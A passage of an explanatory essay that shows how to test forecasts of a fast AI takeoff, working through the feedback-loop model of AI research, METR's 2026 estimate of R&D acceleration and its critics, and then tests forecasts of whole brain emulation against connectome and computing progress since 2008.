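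These results are a good reason to give more weight to people who expected fast progress, and to be suspicious of very low probabilities, when forecasting benchmark scores a year or two ahead. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2060, because neither the XPT nor the AI Digest's survey found that people with a particular view of the long run predicted the short run better.

The XPT's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he affirms it, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

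## How to test the argument for a fast AI takeoff

The forecasts graded so far came due while people were still directing AI research, so a reader has to judge the claim of a fast takeoff by its argument. To do this, the reader can break the argument into steps, find the step the two sides dispute, and ask what each side expected to see first.

| Step in the argument | How it could fail |
|---|---|
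| AI learns to do nearly all AI research | Some of the work, such as choosing what to try, may stay too hard for it |
| The extra labour speeds up the discovery of better software | Experiments also need computing power, data and time |
| Each improvement makes the next one quicker to find | Ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them |
| This continues through many doublings | Software may approach a limit |
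| Skill at AI research carries over to nearly everything else | Other fields may need data that only slow work in the real world can supply |

Sceptics may reject different steps in the argument, or dispute only the timing. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each of the believers' main claims combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there.

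### Past growth against a causal account

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which evidence to start from. Hanson took an outside view. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The first change made growth nearly 300 times faster, and the second 60 times faster. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

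Hanson therefore expected a far stranger future than most economists did, but he doubted it would begin with one AI project suddenly outgrowing the rest of the world. Farming and industry had spread through large populations, and no single village or factory had taken over. He also thought that intelligence consisted mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, which different teams would develop and then copy or buy from each other.

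Yudkowsky replied that the hunters, farmers and engineers of Hanson's three periods all had brains of the same basic design. They improved their tools, but an AI could also improve its own intelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor. The reaction died away as long as each fission set off slightly fewer than one further fission on average, but it grew by itself once the average passed one. He called his method a "weak inside view", good enough to support the general shape of a forecast but not a date.

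Hanson's cases were few and might not resemble AI. Yudkowsky's account contained no measurements, so it couldn't show whether self-improvement would pass the critical point. They mainly disagreed about whether one project could get most of what it needed from its own discoveries. Hanson expected many teams to have similar systems and AI to play a growing role in the economy. Yudkowsky thought one team might pull far ahead after a few insights, with little sign of it in the economy beforehand.

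Yudkowsky and Hanson hadn't agreed on which results would count as evidence. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself within days to play the board game Go better than any person, using a simpler design than its predecessor. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, and Hanson answered that one narrow game showed little about general ability. The evidence since then is mixed. Several companies now have systems of similar ability and earn a lot from them, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But those systems get their wide range of skills from one general training method, which fits badly with his view that intelligence is made up of many separate pieces.

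### Christiano's more continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano took a third position in a 2018 essay, arguing that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Developers have good reasons to make each system as useful as they can, so the effects of AI should build up over successive systems rather than arrive all at once after a long wait.

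People who expect a leap often point to evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology. Their failure to build any doesn't show how well a brain slightly simpler than ours would do if someone designed it for that purpose, as developers do with AI.

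Christiano also proposed a test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, and it could take AI from human level to superintelligence within a few years.

A continuous takeoff can also start soon, so Christiano's alarming forecasts of November 2026 don't mean he has abandoned his argument. If he is right, AI should increasingly speed up research for some time before it replaces researchers. But if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled in 2028, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, because output would not have doubled over four years first.

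### The olympiad bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term question on which their views would give different forecasts. They had trouble finding one, because both expected fairly ordinary progress until AI could do much of the research itself. They settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

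If we take Christiano's forecast as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, the result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance. Christiano had written beforehand that a win would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is also a ratio of 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84.

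The bet is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Both men thought gold was unlikely (as did the XPT's forecasters a year later), so the result mainly shows that AI got better at mathematics faster than either of them expected. It also looks more like steady improvement than a leap, because Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold in 2024, although they took much longer than the contest's time limit. And the 2025 systems failed to solve the hardest problem, which Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving.

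### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have since found a way to measure the third step, which is about whether each improvement makes the next one quicker to find. Suppose software quality is proportional to Eʳ, where E is cumulative research effort. Then r is the number of times quality doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. To double quality, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

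Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software is twice as good, it supplies research effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(−(r−1)/r)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and if r is below 1, they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times better, in the sense that the same computers could do about 1,000 times as much research.

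| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 years |

A machine that could design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. In the row for r = 0.7, AI does all the research too, yet progress slows. With r = 1.5, software becomes infinitely good after about 29 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall, but the formula doesn't predict when.

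In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues say that progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI and the economy, reports that an earlier study by Erdil and colleagues found an r of about 1.25 across fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the same study and calls the evidence inconclusive, but still recommends preparing for explosive growth.

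The simple formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but they may duplicate each other's work. If doubling their number adds only about 41% to their useful output and r is still 1.5, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.79, so progress still speeds up, but much less sharply.

### What the model leaves out

The argument's most important omission is computing power for experiments. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If the published estimates of r come from years when both inputs grew together, and only labour can grow now, r falls to 0.55 times its old value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes about 0.66 to 1.05, which is almost entirely below the critical value of 1.

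This calculation may be too pessimistic, because better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same machines. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. If small experiments can show what will work at large scale, computing power may matter much less. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to tell which is true.

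Training time could also be a bottleneck, because a leading model can take three months or more to train, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the result. Some tasks may also require people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives two conditions that must both hold for an explosion. Software must become more efficient quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, and the share of research that only people can do must shrink quickly enough. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

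In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong the feedback is now. They measured AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15% gain to 4.0 times. They described their calculation as rough and noted that the gain per point had been rising.

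In September 2026, the sceptic Ramez Naam argued that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about how much AI helps researchers now, rather than how the loop works. He expected AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, but saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He also wrote that he could be wrong and that everyone needed better data, and new data arrived less than six weeks later.

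### METR's estimate

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine internal data and interview about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause.

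Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

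Outsiders have to take METR's word for part of the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one of its team members had received and declined a job offer from the company. The public evidence alone supports a weaker conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

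METR's result counts against Naam's view that there was no acceleration to see, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. If AI made researchers more productive once and then stopped improving, progress would be faster for a while and then slow down as ideas got harder to find. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

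### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Because progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better software, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software in turn depends on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the square of the previous figure. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

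Tadepalli thinks even a sevenfold speedup from AI is implausible, although Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speedup would multiply software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of the computing power for experiments would cancel that gain almost exactly, since 0.09^0.45 is about 0.34. If the speedup were that large, Anthropic's researchers should be willing to give up about nine-tenths of that computing power to keep their AI, and Tadepalli doubts that they would be.

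OpenAI asked its researchers a question like this. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. That implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times, and an overall acceleration from AI of 10% to 12%. The comparison is imperfect because these researchers work at a different company and GPT-5.2 was already helping them somewhat. Still, asking people what they would give up seems a better measure than asking how many times faster they feel.

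Tadepalli also argues that METR ruled out training, but not computing power for experiments, as the cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more machines. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict 1.24 times the usual progress without any extra help from AI. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculated that allowing for this growth would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

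This matters for the forecast even if AI's success was the reason for buying the machines. Companies can copy better software in minutes, but chips and data centres take months or years to build, so a speedup that depends on new hardware can't compound as quickly as the simple model assumes. METR's staff saw evidence that Tadepalli did not see, so their 80% figure could still be right. But METR called the figure substantially uncertain, and a reader shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

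### Research tasks done by agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, bears on the first step, whether AI can do nearly all of the research. It measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

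The weak spots matter because the work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most 1/0.54, or 1.9, times as fast. At 79% the limit would be 4.8, and at 25% it would be 1.3. The real effect could be smaller because people have to check the work and researchers probably choose tasks they expect agents to manage.

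The trend is steep, though. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed under only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Several of the people who wrote that paper work at AI companies, and the figures are Anthropic's own. OpenAI expects to take somewhat longer to automate research than the boldest outsiders predict. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which has the same main title as Chan and colleagues' paper, OpenAI aimed for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of agents' work.

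### The November forecasts

Few forecasters had expected acceleration of this size. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. In response, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

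Their forecast draws on several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely on evidence from the same company. The first date is particularly fragile. When a model assigns an observation less than a 4% chance, either the observation or the model is probably wrong. Keeping only the runs that match assumes that the observation is right and that the model's unusual runs are a good guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They found that the date moved later when they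 required runs to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May.

The group had already moved its dates earlier once that year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These changes count in the group's favour if the news was surprising each time. They may also mean that its earlier models gave too little weight to fast progress, which Mowshowitz thinks was a common mistake.

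Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the last step in the argument, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything else. Many people who expect superintelligence to take decades accept that AI is progressing towards automating AI research, but doubt that the last step would soon follow, because they think AI will run short of data about other kinds of work. METR studied progress towards automating AI research but not this last step. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 therefore rests on weaker evidence than their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

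Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind seems to have caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, although many people believed that its internal models were weaker. If AI's help with research now decided the race, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled away. Hanson would have looked for this kind of evidence in 2008. Google DeepMind's progress counts against one project outgrowing the rest, but it is compatible with several companies speeding up together.

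### Which results in 2027 would favour each side

| What to check | Would favour a fast takeoff | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Role of human researchers | A company could dismiss them all and lose little speed | Agents still depend on people to choose projects and rescue failed work |
| Pace of progress | It keeps rising while computing power for experiments grows at its usual rate | It levels off, or rises only as fast as companies add computing power |
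| Gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index | Above 15% | Still near 9% |
| Agents' weakest research tasks | Success rates catch up with those on easier tasks | Success rates stay low while easier tasks approach 100% |
| Work outside AI research | AI improves about as quickly as it does at coding | AI lags wherever good data are scarce |

Most of these checks need figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI for research. Those figures would do much to settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR. Benchmark scores alone may become less useful, since METR warns that scores on many of Anthropic's tests are close to the maximum. A flat score could mean that the tests have become too easy.

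The strongest evidence about takeoff speed would come after a superhuman AI researcher arrives, because the feedback model describes what happens once AI does all the research. If software quality then doubled at shorter and shorter intervals, r would be above 1. If the intervals grew longer, the takeoff would be slowing down, even though the forecast of automated research had come true.

If companies don't deliberately slow down and no such researcher appears by the end of 2027, that will be moderate evidence against the believers. Suppose a believer gives the researcher a 60% chance of appearing by then and a sceptic gives it 10%. Its absence would favour the sceptic by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1, whereas its arrival would favour the believer by 6 to 1. The productivity figures could be more informative by then. A gain still near 9% per point would count against a fast takeoff in 2028 as well,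 while a gain of 14% and rising would suggest that the believers had mainly got the date wrong.

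## How to test the argument for whole brain emulation

The dispute over fast takeoff may look different by the end of 2027, but nobody will be able to score a forecast of human brain emulation for decades. A reader can check parts of the forecast much sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their 2008 roadmap with this in mind, adopting Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing an untried technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. Szabo argued that without such a list, a proposal isn't credible enough to base important decisions on. In the eighteen years since the roadmap was published, some of its assumptions have been tested.

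### Three claims in one forecast

People who say they expect brain emulation may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation is possible | Some level of detail, coarser than atoms, that is enough to reproduce what a brain does | Finer detail keeps changing the behaviour of the whole |
| It will arrive by a given date | Scanning, interpretation and computing are all ready by then | Any one of them falls far behind |
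| It will arrive before human-level AI | All of this happens before AI developers succeed by other means | AI that can do most human jobs |

Robin Hanson's scenario depends on better computers, scanners and cell models. He told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that these weren't good enough yet to make ems (emulated brains), but that all three probably would be "within roughly a century". In *The Age of Em* (2016), ems then displace people in most jobs. They couldn't do that if cheaper AI had already taken those jobs, so the scenario also assumes that human minds will still be worth copying when the technology is ready.

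According to a review published by Econlib (2016), Hanson should have spent far more time defending his basic assumptions against the alternatives. One reader of the review doubted the economics even if the technology worked, because an emulated person might start by demanding to be treated like everyone else.

### What the roadmap predicted

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the parts of the technology to advance for different reasons. A huge market pays for better computers, whereas microscopes and models of neurons depend on research grants. They thought progress would be hardest to forecast on a few tasks that almost nobody was working on, such as working out from an image how a cell behaves. They based their dates on computing, the easiest part to extrapolate. The table gives the year when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power to emulate one human brain.

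| What the model tracks | Operations per second | If supercomputer prices set the pace | If ordinary computer prices do |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| The electrical state of each piece of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

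A project with $1 billion could start 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other trend. Almost any date this century fits some version of the forecast, so the table is more useful for checking the trends than for choosing a year.

Two of the roadmap's other statements were easier to test. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They also thought the most likely obstacles to large emulations were a lack of computing power and a lack of money for big scanning facilities.

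### Sandberg's probabilities

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) turned the roadmap into a probability distribution for when emulation will arrive. Each run randomly draws a necessary level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computer prices, and the years in which scanning and neuroscience will be good enough. Emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so faster progress in any but the slowest of the three doesn't change the date.

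Across 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. But these figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. Including them lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. Both estimates assume that brains can be emulated, and Sandberg didn't try to estimate how likely that is.

An earlier version of the model, which used different data on computer prices, gave a similar median of 2059, but only among runs that reached emulation. Because 51% of runs never did, the overall chance by 2059 was only about 25%. The two versions also differed in what caused the delay. Computing was the last part to be ready in 56% of cases with the newer data and 32% with the older data, where neuroscience was usually last.

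Hanson complained in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the model made the cost of computing level off by about 2040. Sandberg later added a version without that limit. He described the model's inputs as largely his own guesses. The model is mainly useful for showing which of those guesses matter.

### Mapping and computing since 2008

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on five species: a worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and humans. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

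The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans*, whose map was published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain, with 86 billion, would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall by a further factor of 8,600, to about one cent. It fell by a factor of 165 in about 40 years, and at that average pace the remaining drop would take about 70 more years.

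That estimate is very rough. AI now does much of the tracing, which could make it much faster, but mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish larva's, so $100 is probably too low a starting point. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest mapped piece of human brain is the same size, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

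Computing has advanced further. A single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and large clusters have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons. A web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is ten times the roadmap's figure for a model of firing neurons, but only a thousandth of its figure for a model with full electrical detail. Much of the second difference is probably because the 2025 report's estimates divide a neuron into at most five compartments, while the roadmap allowed about 10,000.

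The report and its summary give different estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a mouse brain. One gives about 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ operations per second) and the other 5 to 10 petaflops. On the roadmap's price trends, closing a gap that large would take between 6 and 13 years.

The faster of those trends has clearly failed. It predicted that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2019. The first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test, Frontier, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The slower trend, which gave 2042, could still be right. Sandberg had also expected memory to be ready many years before processing power, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the links between processors are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

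### What a scan leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but a working model also requires data on how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds to its inputs. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing wiring diagrams, reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties.

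Researchers could measure some of this by recording a living brain. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once while distinguishing each one. The best results cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*. In mice, the record is about a million neurons (roughly 1% of the brain). Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but they have to record while the animal is alive, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to continue to advance faster than recording in mammals. Anyone emulating a mammal would then have to infer how its neurons behave from their structure, which nobody can do reliably yet.

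The delay can last decades. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years. Their models reproduce some of its behaviour, but none emulates it faithfully. Sandberg and Bostrom rightly listed the step from structure to function among their main uncertainties and noted that the worm's electrical properties were poorly known. But they were wrong to expect that computing power and funding for scanning would limit progress more.

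The most useful new data would show both the wiring and the activity of the same brain. Such data were extremely rare in 2025. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that Google and its collaborators have since released a preliminary dataset of this kind for a larval zebrafish.

### The virtual flies of 2026

The same announcement, on 3 September 2026, presented a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by neuron count. The FlyWire project's map of a female fly's brain, published in October 2024, has 139,255 neurons. The male map also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace paths from the senses to the neurons that control movement.

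Six months earlier, the startup Eon Systems had released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, and its chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains how the demonstration worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in a simplified model of the female brain. It ran the model for 15 milliseconds, read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and translated it into a command such as "turn left" or "groom". A separate model of the fly's body, already able to walk and groom, carried out the command.

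A short list of rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledged in its write-up that some of the links between brain and body were arbitrary and that the work didn't prove structure alone was enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington ran a control experiment. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body and used machine learning to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. If a simulated worm connectome can make a fly's body walk after enough training, then a walking fly is hardly evidence that the computer has reproduced the fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of the 2025 report's contributors, agreed that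 Eon's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model".

The September connectome set off another round of videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote that nobody had uploaded a fly and gave reasons that apply to all such demonstrations so far. A connectome records how many connections run between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers guess these values, take them from other studies or adjust them until the model works. Many of the demonstrations also relied on extra training. The fly in the Beat Saber video had learned one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

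Shiu's earlier scientific work is better evidence that emulation is possible. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain that gave every neuron identical properties and based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses. It still predicted which neurons would respond to certain stimuli and identified circuits for feeding and grooming. Wiring alone evidently carries a lot of information about what a fly's brain does. But Mineault points out that one fly's brain is much like another's and that its wiring largely determines how it works, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. So success with flies may not carry over to mice.

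*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* describes a better test than any of these videos. Researchers would train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation remembers the training. A simulation built from a list of behavioral rules or from another animal's brain would fail, because it would not contain what the trained animal learned.

### What specialists expect

The roadmap's mid-century date had no expert survey to set it against until 2025, when Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published *What are memories made of?*, a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median respondent saw about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would, in theory, be enough to create a successful emulation. Their median dates for the first emulations were:

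| Animal | Neuroscientists' median date |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2045 |
| Mouse | 2065 |
| Human | 2125 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast is an outlier, about 75 years earlier than these specialists' forecast, but they were estimating when emulation would become feasible, which could be well before anyone achieves it. The forecasts also differ on the gap between mouse and human emulation. The roadmap put simple mammals only one or two decades ahead of humans because it counted only the extra computing. The neuroscientists' dates for mice and humans are 60 years apart, which makes sense if scanning and understanding a much larger brain are separate problems from computing.

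Eon's own forecast is a far bigger outlier for its date. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the company wants to build a full emulation of a mouse brain within two years, by about March 2028. By then, it would need to map the other 99.8% of the brain and work out how to infer function from structure.

The digital minds survey is less helpful because it covered any computer system with subjective experience. Its medians for 2040 ranged from 15% to 50.5% across groups, but these are only upper limits on each group's estimate of the chance of a conscious emulation by then. If Sandberg's 2.4% is even roughly right, nearly all of the expected digital minds would have to be other kinds of AI system.

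### Which parts were on time

| Part of the 2008 forecast | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can already run insect-sized models | One graphics processor is enough | On time |
| A full image of a human brain takes about 1 zettabyte | The 2025 estimate is 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | Close |
| Supercomputer prices fall tenfold every 3.7 years | Prices fell much more slowly | Late |
| Researchers could attempt to emulate an invertebrate at once | Complete wiring diagrams of worms and flies, but no faithful emulation | Late |
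| Computing and scanning money are the likeliest limits | Data on how neurons behave are the main limit | Mostly wrong |

The parts that were on time are mainly those that large industries or well-funded laboratories wanted anyway. The step that only emulation strictly needs, turning a scan into the right model of a particular brain, has progressed least. News of faster chips or larger simulations should therefore change the forecast little. A worm that passed the training test would be much more informative, because it would show that someone had turned a scan into the right model at least once.

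### Whether emulation will come before AI

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI because it had a well-defined goal, while nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. They did mention that AI might overtake emulation. AI then improved enormously without anyone settling on such a measure, so being able to list the remaining steps to a goal evidently doesn't mean the goal is near.

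This has most weakened the claim that emulation will arrive before AGI. Even before the autumn's evidence of faster progress, LEAP's experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Someone who accepted those figures and Sandberg's median of 2064 could still give emulation a fair chance of arriving first. If they accepted the neuroscientists' date of 2125 instead, they would have to give it very little chance, unless AI stalls or governments stop its development for a long time.

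Progress in AI also makes early emulation more plausible, because AI can do more of the tracing and modelling, and perhaps eventually the neuroscience. A person might reasonably expect superhuman AI in 2035 and the first human emulation in 2045. Emulation would then arrive 19 years before Sandberg's median, but Hanson's economy of ems would never happen, because AI would already be doing the work.

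People who study emulation have begun to lower their expectations. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who entered the field mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI writes that rapid AI development has made them less certain that emulation will help. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* asks whether emulations could arrive in time to make developing superintelligence safer, a much more modest hope than arriving first.

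### Why study an unlikely scenario

Hanson thinks emulation deserves a book even if it isn't the most likely future. He told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books exploring different scenarios, then every scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one, and that his meets this standard.

He has also argued that people should spread their attention across scenarios more evenly than the probabilities alone suggest, because the first few people to study a scenario make the easiest discoveries. Sandberg recounts in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* that Hanson guessed 100 times as many people worked on ordinary AI as on emulation, though AI was probably not 100 times as likely. If AI is 12 times as likely to come first, and the value of one more researcher is proportional to a scenario's probability divided by the number of people already studying it, then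 one more researcher would do about eight times as much good on emulation as on AI. The advantage disappears if AI is 100 times as likely, so the argument still depends on a rough estimate of the probabilities. It also assumes that the two scenarios matter about equally.

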